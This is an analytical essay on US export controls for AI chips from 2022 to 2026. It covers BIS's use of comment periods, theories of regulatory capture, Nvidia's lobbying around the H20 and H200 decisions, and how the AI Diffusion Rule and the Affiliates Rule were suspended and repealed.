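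The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did best with its first rule. It extended the comment deadline from 12 December 2022 to 31 January 2023 so that people could take account of what they learned from its outreach. It received 43 responsive comments, according to an extract from its reply that the American Economic Association (2023) published. BIS answered them in two interim final rules in October 2023, one on chips and the other on chipmaking equipment, and in the equipment rule it grouped its answers under 63 topics. The answers came eight and a half months after comments closed, which was quicker than the agencies in GAO's two examples.

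At least two changes responded to problems that companies had raised. BIS replaced the undefined term "operations" with total processing performance. It also narrowed the restrictions on "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies), who under the 2022 rule had needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they worked for a foreign firm. Americans employed by companies based in the United States or certain allied countries no longer needed one. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2023) wrote that BIS refined these restrictions to avoid "unintended impacts" and added its earlier guidance to the regulations.

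BIS had issued that guidance within weeks of the 2022 rule, long before comments closed. Some of the relief therefore came from questions companies asked officials directly. The full exemption took 13 months, and in that time some Americans had to stop working on Chinese projects for employers whose work BIS later allowed.

BIS refused other requests, including a six-month delay before rules take effect. On the main question of how much to restrict, it chose to restrict more. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the new rules as expanding the controls. BIS could learn without comments that Nvidia had got around the old test. The commenters got clearer definitions and fewer side effects, which is roughly the result to expect if comments mainly help by supplying outside knowledge.

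The later rules have a thinner record:

| Interim final rule | Comments | What BIS did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first limits on chips and equipment | 43 | Answered them in October 2023, in two new interim final rules |
| October 2023, revised limits | Open until 17 January 2024 | Corrected errors in April 2024; drew partly on public comments for its January 2025 rule on chip factories |
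| December 2024, memory and equipment | 13 on the docket by mid-March 2025 | Amended the rule in January 2025, while comments were still open |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | Open until 15 May 2025 | Announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule |
| September 2025, Affiliates Rule | Received | Suspended the rule after a deal with China; deferred the comments |
| November 2026, remote access | Open until 19 January 2027 | – |

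Formal comments cannot explain most of these changes, since BIS made them before the comment periods ended or because of a trade agreement. But some of the same companies were also taking their objections directly to officials and the press.

Late comment can also help an agency prepare its next rule, as the October 2023 rules show. BIS asked for comment on problems it had not yet solved, including how factories should treat chip designs that customers send them. It extended the original December deadline by a month, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS regulated the handling of customers' designs in January 2025. In November 2026 it tightened that rule by reducing the ways factories and packaging companies can show that a chip falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster.

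The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) noted that BIS also wanted comments on access to cloud services for developing AI foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. Comments closed in January 2024, and BIS issued the remote access rule 34 months later. BIS had therefore consulted the public on the subject of the rule but not on its contents, such as the threshold of 12,000,000 units and the test for linked data centres, which it had not published when comments closed.

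BIS has little time to act on comments about those details. The comment period closes 29 days before existing data centres need their licences. To change the terms by then, BIS would have to read the comments, answer them and amend the rule within those 29 days, or postpone the licensing deadline.

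## Who shapes a rule that few people follow?

Some of the companies affected by the chip rules took their objections straight to officials instead of relying on formal comments. Economists and political scientists have long argued that such private access helps organised business most when the public pays least attention, and research on other agencies supports this view. It is much harder to prove that business influence explains a particular decision, such as the US government's reversals on allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China.

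### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often lose to small ones. Suppose a rule would earn one company $100 million and cost 100 million households $1 each. The total gain and loss are equal, but the company would gladly pay a lobbyist $1 million to support the rule. No household would spend an hour opposing it to save $1, especially since each would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not it had helped.

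In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, because it can offer politicians votes and money in return for protection from competitors.

Chip controls resemble Olson's example. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that a new licence requirement for a single chip could cost it up to $5.5 billion. If selling that chip made a war more dangerous, the harm would fall on the whole public, and nobody could calculate one person's share.

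Stigler's account does not explain why organised industries sometimes lose. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper proposed an explanation based on salience, meaning how much voters care about an issue. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Those rules help decide who controls large companies, but few voters pay attention to them.

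In his account, politicians gain little from mastering a subject that will not move votes, so parties and legislatures mostly leave it alone. Managers stay involved because their jobs are at stake. They also know more about the subject than officials and journalists, who tend to defer to them. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog review of the book, identifies that deference and strong lobbying capacity as the managers' main sources of influence. Governments also refer such questions to expert committees, and companies appoint many of the members. Managers can therefore get the rules they want without relying on campaign donations. Their advantage shrinks when a scandal or crisis makes voters care, because politicians can then win votes by opposing them.

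A study by the political scientist Mark Smith, described in the magazine American Affairs, fits this argument. Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, had taken a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Companies usually unite on prominent issues, where politicians have an electoral reason to resist them.

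Low attention can help other organised groups too. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, a later article by Culpepper (2021), cited research showing that powerful Danish unions also benefit from settling matters out of public view. Security officials who want tighter chip controls might benefit in the same way.

### Who takes part in rulemaking

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 comments on about 40 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with the final rules. Businesses sent more than 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 6 per cent. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of comments rose. That doesn't prove that agencies gave in to pressure, since companies may have had better evidence about what a rule would cost or whether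 it would work.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) also looked at the period before a rule is proposed. They examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009, each for a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The law did not require the EPA to record its contacts with outside groups before it published a proposal, but the agency had logged many of them. Law students sorted the entries by date, type and sender.

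On average, the EPA logged 178 contacts about each rule before proposing it. Companies and their associations made 84 informal contacts, such as letters, calls and meetings, and exchanged another 86 documents with the agency in response to its formal requests for information. Public interest groups made 0.7 contacts, so the EPA heard informally from industry about 120 times as often. State regulators made nine contacts.

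The imbalance continued after the proposal, when industry sent 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of those changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

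Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because scholars consider it resistant to the usual forms of capture, such as gifts and cosy relationships with industry. If industry dominates there, the procedure is a more likely cause than the staff. Low public attention also fits the findings. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules, in 32 articles over 19 years. Public interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on the rules covered and 1.4 on the others. But about 60 per cent of the coverage came after the comment period closed, so the groups' involvement may have attracted the reporters.

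The study is limited because the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule, and they could not measure how much each change mattered. Their coders also often disagreed, especially about changes that favoured public interest groups. The EPA may have proposed strict rules because it expected to have to weaken them. Environmental groups had also concentrated on another stage of the process. The EPA issued 73 per cent of the rules under court orders after lawsuits over missed deadlines, which Wagner and colleagues think environmental groups probably brought. Those groups helped determine when the EPA regulated, but industry had far more influence over what the rules contained.

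Lobbyists get another opportunity to influence a rule when the White House reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, analysed more than 1,500 rules at that stage. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

Companies can also stop a proposal from appearing. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) distinguishes "agenda building", in which groups shape what an agency proposes, from "agenda blocking", in which they keep a subject off its list. Researchers who count changes to published rules will miss blocking. Blocking might have happened during the four years in which Chinese companies could rent chips abroad, although disagreement inside the government may also explain part of that delay.

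### More procedure may not bring in more people

If industry dominates formal comment, requiring BIS to propose its rules first would not necessarily bring in a wider public. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2006) found that citizens' comments remained sparse even after the internet made commenting easy, and concluded that the larger obstacles are knowledge and motivation. Few people know enough about linked data centres, for example, to write a useful comment on them.

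*Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, attributes this bias to the courts, because agencies must answer detailed comments to avoid losing in court and regulated companies write most of those comments. BIS has no such duty, so companies and everyone else would gain less from a BIS comment period than from an EPA one.

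Comments may also change a rule's wording more than its aims. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, covers rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer language but to a significantly smaller share of requests to change policy.

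The better argument for a comment period at BIS is that it leaves a record. When BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that officials had considered companies' views during eight months of work, according to Export Compliance Daily. Nvidia said that officials had drafted the rule in secret, and trade associations had complained to the president about a lack of consultation. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have met some companies and not others, or listened without showing them a draft. A public docket would at least have shown what companies told the government in writing.

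### What would count as capture

Capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of a regulated industry or another organised group, and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose it far too readily. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because he expected it to come round to the railways' point of view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what Olney expected, not what the commission did.

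They also criticise Stigler for suggesting that researchers could infer a policy's real purpose from its effects. As the economist Roger Noll observed, any regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners is almost certain to find them. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken.
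2. Show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Few cases meet this standard. The best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the airline business, but Carpenter and Moss doubt that even this case meets the third part of the standard.

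Moss and Carpenter also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains overall. In the book's conclusion, they suggest that most regulation may be weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The right remedy depends on the degree of capture. If Nvidia had shaped one licensing policy in its favour, Congress or BIS might need to fix that policy, but that alone would not justify abandoning US chip controls.

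### The H20 and H200 decisions

In early April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club in Florida. On 9 April NPR reported that after the dinner the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 chip. According to Nvidia's filing, the government told the company that day that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, so the public learned of it only when Nvidia told investors on 15 April. The company later recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered and could not sell.

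Huang met Trump again on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Officials gave different reasons for the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip in the talks. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that selling weaker chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology and deny customers to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

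In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. He said he had first asked Huang for 20 per cent. The plan faced two legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

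Trump went further on 8 December, five days after another meeting with Huang. He announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. He said he had told President Xi Jinping. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Its TPP is more than three times the main limit that BIS set in 2023.

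Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It published this final rule on 15 January 2026, effective that day, and did not ask for comments before or after. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS named alongside the H200 as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the limit to admit that chip too.

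Exporters must meet further conditions:

- **Volume.** BIS measures the cap of half the American total in processing power, separately for each chip model, and counts American sales from the chip's launch until the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send China up to 500,000, even if Americans had since moved on to newer chips.
- **Supply.** Sales to China may not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
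- **Testing.** The outside laboratory that checks each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States and do the work there. It may test a sample.
- **Users.** The exporter must list Chinese and certain other foreign customers who will use the chips remotely, and confirm that no military user will have access.

The BIS rule does not mention a payment to the government, although its testing requirement could raise money. The White House arranged the payment separately, as the Covington lawyers Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) explain in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*. A presidential proclamation that took effect the same day put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of chips with similar specifications, except where the imports help to build up the American technology industry. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, but the new licensing policy applies only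 to exports from the United States, so the chips must enter the country for testing. Flanagan and colleagues presume that they incur the tariff on entry. A tariff on imports also avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

The Chinese government reportedly told companies that it would approve purchases of the H200 only in special cases, such as for research institutions. Flanagan and colleagues warned that Chinese regulators might block many of the sales that BIS was now willing to license.

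### Lobbying on both sides

The campaign group Issue One calculated that Nvidia's federal lobbying spending rose almost eightfold in 2025 to nearly $5 million, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Meta spent $26 million. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter of 2025, summarised by the data company Quiver Quantitative, lists changes to the export regulations, the implementation of ECRA and the Chip Security Act. Nvidia and AMD both lobbied on changes to export rules again in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

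Even $5 million is about a tenth of one per cent of the $4.5 billion charge that Nvidia took over the H20, so the spending is what one would expect from Olson's argument. But spending is a poor measure of influence. Lobbying reports list topics and the offices that lobbyists contacted, but not the arguments they made. They also generally leave out a chief executive's own conversations with the president. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes frequent White House visits as part of the technology companies' approach.

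Opponents of the sales were organised too. In late July 2025, 20 security specialists and former officials wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse the H20 decision. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the GAIN AI Act. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang about Nvidia's plans in China. According to Legis1, which tracks Congress, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called Trump's export deal a "dangerous misuse" of the controls.

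Industry was divided over chip export controls. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has publicly supported strict controls, which also hinder its Chinese competitors. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. By then Anthropic and OpenAI were each spending more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips, had backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority.

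Olson's model of one organised company and a silent public only partly fits this case, because chip buyers, rival AI companies and security specialists all had reasons to organise against Nvidia. None of them represents the general public, but together they gave officials information and arguments that Nvidia would not have supplied.

### Capture, presidential policy or trade bargaining

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the government made eight main decisions about sales of AI chips. Five went against Nvidia's commercial interests: the rules of 2022 and 2023, the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 letter and the remote access rule. Three went in its favour: the end of enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 reversal and the H200 decision. This record is evidence against the view that Nvidia controls its regulator, though it leaves out any restrictions that lobbying prevented.

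The three favourable decisions all came between May 2025 and January 2026. During that period Nvidia was lobbying heavily, a new president was setting his own policy, and the United States was negotiating with China over tariffs and rare earths. The timing alone cannot show which of these mattered most.

**Capture.** The reversals in July and December each came within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump, but the April licence requirement also followed a meeting. Trump continued to withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and the H200 came with a volume cap and a 25 per cent charge. Nvidia might have accepted those terms in exchange for market access, which would make this weak capture at most. The term "capture" also fits an agency better than a president, and here Trump announced the policy before BIS wrote it down.

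Selling the H200 to China served the public as well as Nvidia if Sacks is right that sales weaken Huawei, but it was a mistake if the United States benefits most from limiting Chinese computing power. Anyone alleging regulatory capture would have to defend the second view before Nvidia's meetings could count as evidence.

Presidential policy is one possible explanation. The administration had made it a goal to spread American AI technology abroad, and selling older chips under conditions is consistent with that. Presidential policy explains the speed of the changes less well, since the same president restricted the H20 in April and released it in July. In the preamble to its January rule, BIS asserted that the change was necessary for the security benefits of American leadership in AI, but it did not estimate what Chinese developers could do with the chips.

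Trade bargaining may have influenced the decisions on the H20 and H200 chips. Lutnick and Bessent both tied the H20 to the talks with China, and Trump told Xi about the H200 before announcing it. Officials may have exaggerated the link to present a commercial concession as a diplomatic success. China's reluctance to buy either chip also makes it doubtful that China had demanded them, though a government can want a restriction lifted and still protect its own chipmakers from the imports.

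These explanations can be true together. Nvidia might, for example, have persuaded the president that the H20 was safe enough to offer in the negotiations. The following evidence would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Government specialists advised against the sales, and officials overruled them after contact with Nvidia; text or thresholds that Nvidia supplied | Officials had settled on the policy before the company lobbied for it |
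| Presidential policy | A security assessment that predates Huang's meetings; the same reasoning applied to other chips and countries | Officials tightened or relaxed the terms with each round of trade talks |
| Trade bargaining | Negotiating records that pair the chips with a Chinese concession | The sales policy survived after China withdrew its side of the deal |

Most of these records are not public. ECRA makes licence applications confidential, though congressional committees can ask for them. A committee could also question the officials who reviewed the H200 decision, and it would learn more from the dates on their drafts than from lobbying totals.

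### Was the decision still obscure?

BIS imposed the H20 requirement in a private letter, whereas Trump announced the H200 policy to millions of followers and newspapers around the world reported it. Senators of both parties objected. Yet Nvidia did better in December than in April, when few people were watching, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of Culpepper would suggest.

The theory still holds if salience means, as Culpepper took it to, an issue's importance to the average voter compared with other issues. Heavy coverage and angry senators do not show that many voters ranked chip sales alongside prices or immigration. If few did, Trump risked few votes by siding with Nvidia. But the theory would still need adjusting, because Nvidia's chief executive dealt directly with the president rather than relying on quiet committees and deference to experts.

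Culpepper anticipated part of this in a 2021 article, where he wrote that individual companies were overtaking business associations as political actors, and that populist parties in power were no more averse to private deals with business than other parties. He also warned that public attention restrains business only when people get the same news. In this case, Trump's supporters could read about a 25 per cent payment to the United States while his critics read about arming a rival.

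In *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the sociologists Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen (2021) add that people create a subject's salience. A company or politician can raise or lower it by choosing how to describe a decision. Public criticism can still have quick effects, as when OpenAI changed the terms of its Pentagon contract. BIS's release of the remote access rule during the Megaspeed scandal also fits Culpepper's theory, although officials had begun work on the rule earlier.

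People can also pay attention to a decision without examining its details. Politicians argued about whether China should have the H200 at all. The January rule set how many it could have, and that limit can only rise because BIS based it on total American sales since the chip's launch. A chip buyer or security specialist might well have questioned the formula, but BIS had not invited comments.

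## How such rules are undone, and who can stop them

BIS took five weeks to turn President Trump's announcement about the H200 into a regulation. It took eighteen months to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule after his administration decided to drop it, although ECRA allowed BIS to repeal the rule at any time. In the meantime the rule was still law, but officials had orders not to enforce it, and exporters had to judge the risk of ignoring it.

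### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

Until January 2025 BIS required licences for advanced chips going to China and a few dozen other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it by country:

- Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could go on buying chips almost freely.
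- About 120 countries, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Malaysia, faced caps. Each could import about 790 million units of TPP in total between 2025 and 2027, which is roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year did not count towards the cap, and companies that met security standards could apply for larger allowances.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

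American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one of the capped countries.

BIS also controlled the weights of the most powerful AI models for the first time. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of its training without needing the chips to train it. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries were mostly exempt.

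The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its interim final rule on AI diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule aimed to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule also set security standards for storing AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

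The rule took legal effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Comments also closed on 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), so BIS could not have answered them before companies had to comply. The delay also gave the new administration 115 days to abandon the rule before most of its requirements applied.

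Because BIS issued an interim final rule, its text replaced older provisions immediately, and anyone who wanted to undo it had to decide which of those provisions to restore. If BIS had published only a proposal, the new officials could have dropped it and left the existing regulations as they were.

### Dropped by press release

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. According to O'Melveny (2025), it cited industry's concerns about innovation and access to foreign markets, as well as damage to relations with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. President Trump began a visit to Saudi Arabia, one of the capped countries, the same day.

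BIS published two versions of its press release on the AI Diffusion Rule. The website version used the word "announced" for the rescission, and the downloadable copy used "initiated". Law firms also described the action differently. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) told clients that BIS had rescinded the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) made the same claim in its headline but explained in the text that the department had only initiated a rescission.

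Akin's wording was the accurate one, because the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, and the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda included an entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Neither the repeal nor the replacement appeared that year.

### Why GAO called the press release a rule

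Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it was, BIS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect, and Congress could have cancelled it. GAO gives opinions on such questions but cannot enforce them.

GAO published its answer on 12 May 2026 in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The CRA borrows the APA's definition of a rule, which covers any agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements law or policy. GAO found each element in the press release:

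- The statement came from an agency. ECRA gives the power over exports to the president but directs him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department, and GAO concluded that Commerce had used its own statutory authority. This mattered because the definition does not cover a president's own actions.
- It applied to everyone subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, and it concerned future conduct.
- It changed policy, because officials would no longer apply a rule that Commerce called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

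Commerce replied that the press release only began a longer process and so was not a final decision, relying on a test that courts use to decide when a company may sue an agency. GAO answered that the CRA exists for Congress's oversight and does not depend on whether a private party could sue. It also contrasted the announcement with draft guidance from another Commerce office. GAO had decided in 2024 that the guidance was not a rule because the office was still taking comments on it, whereas BIS had asked for no comments and had already instructed its enforcement staff.

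The CRA exempts three kinds of rule, but GAO found that the announcement fit none of them. It was not a rule about particular parties because it named none, and it was not a rule about agency management because its main purpose was to relieve industry. The third exemption covers rules on an agency's organisation and procedure that do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO accepted that orders to enforcement staff were a matter of procedure, but found that they substantially affected outsiders by suspending licensing and reporting duties. Part of GAO's evidence was Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

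The hardest part of the decision is distinguishing this announcement from ordinary choices about enforcement. GAO had earlier decided that the Education Department's "on-ramp" for student loans fell within the procedural exemption. For twelve months, the department did not treat borrowers who missed payments as in default or report them to credit bureaus. GAO reasoned that borrowers still owed the money, interest kept accruing, and the leniency had an end date. Commerce could argue that exporters were in much the same position, because the AI Diffusion Rule remained law.

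The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security had set aside an entire rule for everyone, with no end date, and was acting as if it had already repealed it. GAO's reading fits the purpose of the Congressional Review Act, since an agency could otherwise avoid Congress by suspending rules in press releases. It is less clear how the reading applies to partial cases, such as an agency that stops enforcing half of a rule for two years.

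GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal was not yet reviewable, because BIS had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. Congress could therefore review the decision to ignore the rule but not the plan to repeal it.

### ECRA's exemption, and what Congress did

GAO did not discuss ECRA's exemption from the APA. In describing the steps BIS would need to take to repeal the rule, it cited section 553, the APA's rulemaking section, which does not apply to BIS's export rules. GAO's conclusion still holds, because BIS had issued no repeal of any kind. But GAO also treated the absence of a comment process as a sign that the non-enforcement policy was final, and that inference is weaker for an agency that is free to skip comment.

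The exemption covers the APA section that defines a rule, so Commerce might have argued that the CRA, which borrows that definition, did not apply to BIS. GAO's summary of the department's reply does not mention this argument, which would probably have failed. The CRA is a separate chapter of the U.S. Code that applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and BIS sends Congress other rules it issues under ECRA.

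Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record on 18 May (*U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*, 2026). Under Senate practice, this starts the period in which senators can force a vote on a rule that an agency never submitted. But Congress did not cancel the policy, and BIS followed it until repealing the AI Diffusion Rule six months later.

A vote would have had limited effect. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution against his own administration's policy, and even a successful resolution would have removed the announcement without requiring BIS to bring any cases.

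The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking their transactions against it. BIS had not sent the press release to Congress and had not indicated whether it would.

### An old requirement inside an unenforced rule

Nineteen days after GAO's decision, BIS had to explain which part of the AI Diffusion Rule it was enforcing. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' sites abroad. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips from its old section of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, and BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement that May.

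An exporter who read the regulations and the press release together could reasonably have concluded that the older duty had also lapsed. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it had not. The same paragraph of the regulations was in force for chips going to Chinese-owned companies but not for chips going to anyone else in countries where exporters had needed no licence before 2025. BIS added that legitimate data centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice.

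The guidance may well have correctly described what BIS meant in 2025. But BIS had said only that it would not enforce the rule's "new" requirements, without listing them, and exporters waited more than a year for an official answer. A formal repeal in May 2025 would have needed exact text, so BIS would have had to specify then which requirements it meant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security finally repealed the rule in the interim final rule of 19 November 2026, whose main subject was remote access to chips. The press release about that rule did not mention the repeal. Morrison Foerster found that BIS had removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but not all of it:

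| Provision | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement and country caps | Repealed. BIS restored the earlier list of countries and added five more, including Malaysia |
| Control on model weights | Repealed, with no replacement in the new rule |
| Licence exception for chip manufacturing | Kept |
| US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made advanced chips, wherever they are going | Kept |

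BIS also made the repeal harder for Congress to reverse by combining it with new restrictions on China, because a CRA resolution cancels a whole rule. Members who wanted to restore the control on model weights would also have to cancel the remote access controls, which they are likely to support.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS handled its next reversal more carefully. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 added together the stakes of listed companies when applying its 50 per cent threshold. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a supplier and another 25 per cent, the restrictions automatically covered the supplier, even though it was not listed itself. Exporters therefore had to investigate who owned their customers.

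After the trade deal with China that November, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended these provisions from 10 November 2025 and reinstated them from 10 November 2026, so exporters could see in one document what would apply on each date. BIS estimated that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications.

On 9 November 2026, one day before the provisions were due to take effect again, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended their suspension to 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry announced the same day that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, and linked this to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also linked the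 American extension to the talks.

BIS did not mention China or the talks in either suspension. In 2025 it wrote that it would use the year to keep evaluating American interests in the unlisted affiliates, and in 2026 it gave no reason. A reader of the Federal Register could not have learned why the government twice decided to leave these companies unrestricted.

Because BIS had sent the 2025 suspension to Congress, senators could challenge it under the CRA. Warren and ten other Democrats, including the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, introduced *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 5 March. It reached the Senate's calendar, the list of business ready for the floor, by 30 April. The resolution did not stop the suspension, which ran for its full year and then continued.

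### What each check can reach

For most agencies, the main obstacle to undoing a rule is a lawsuit. In its 1983 decision on arbitrary rules, the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify removing a rule as carefully as making one. The Reagan administration had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. In 2020 the Court blocked the Trump administration's first attempt to end protection from deportation for people brought to the United States as children, partly because officials had not considered how those people had come to rely on it. A company that had built a data centre relying on an old rule could make a similar argument against most agencies.

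Courts can also act quickly when an agency wrongly skips public comment. In March 2026, a federal court in Washington struck down the main parts of an interim final rule on immigration appeals, in a case brought by the Amica Center for Immigrant Rights. The rule would have cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10. The court found that the Justice Department should have taken comments first.

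ECRA bars both kinds of claim against BIS's export rules. The May 2025 announcement was also protected by the Supreme Court's presumption, dating from 1985, that judges may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court left open an exception for a general policy so extreme that the agency abandons its statutory duties, but even without ECRA, a challenger would have struggled to show that declining to enforce one export rule fit that exception.

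The Congressional Review Act (CRA) does apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Senators who back a resolution to cancel a rule can force a vote within the 60-day period, and opponents cannot filibuster it. A simple majority in each house is enough to pass the resolution, but the president must then sign it or Congress must override a veto. The law therefore works best just after a change of president. Congress had cancelled 20 rules by the end of 2024, nearly all of them written under the president who had just left office.

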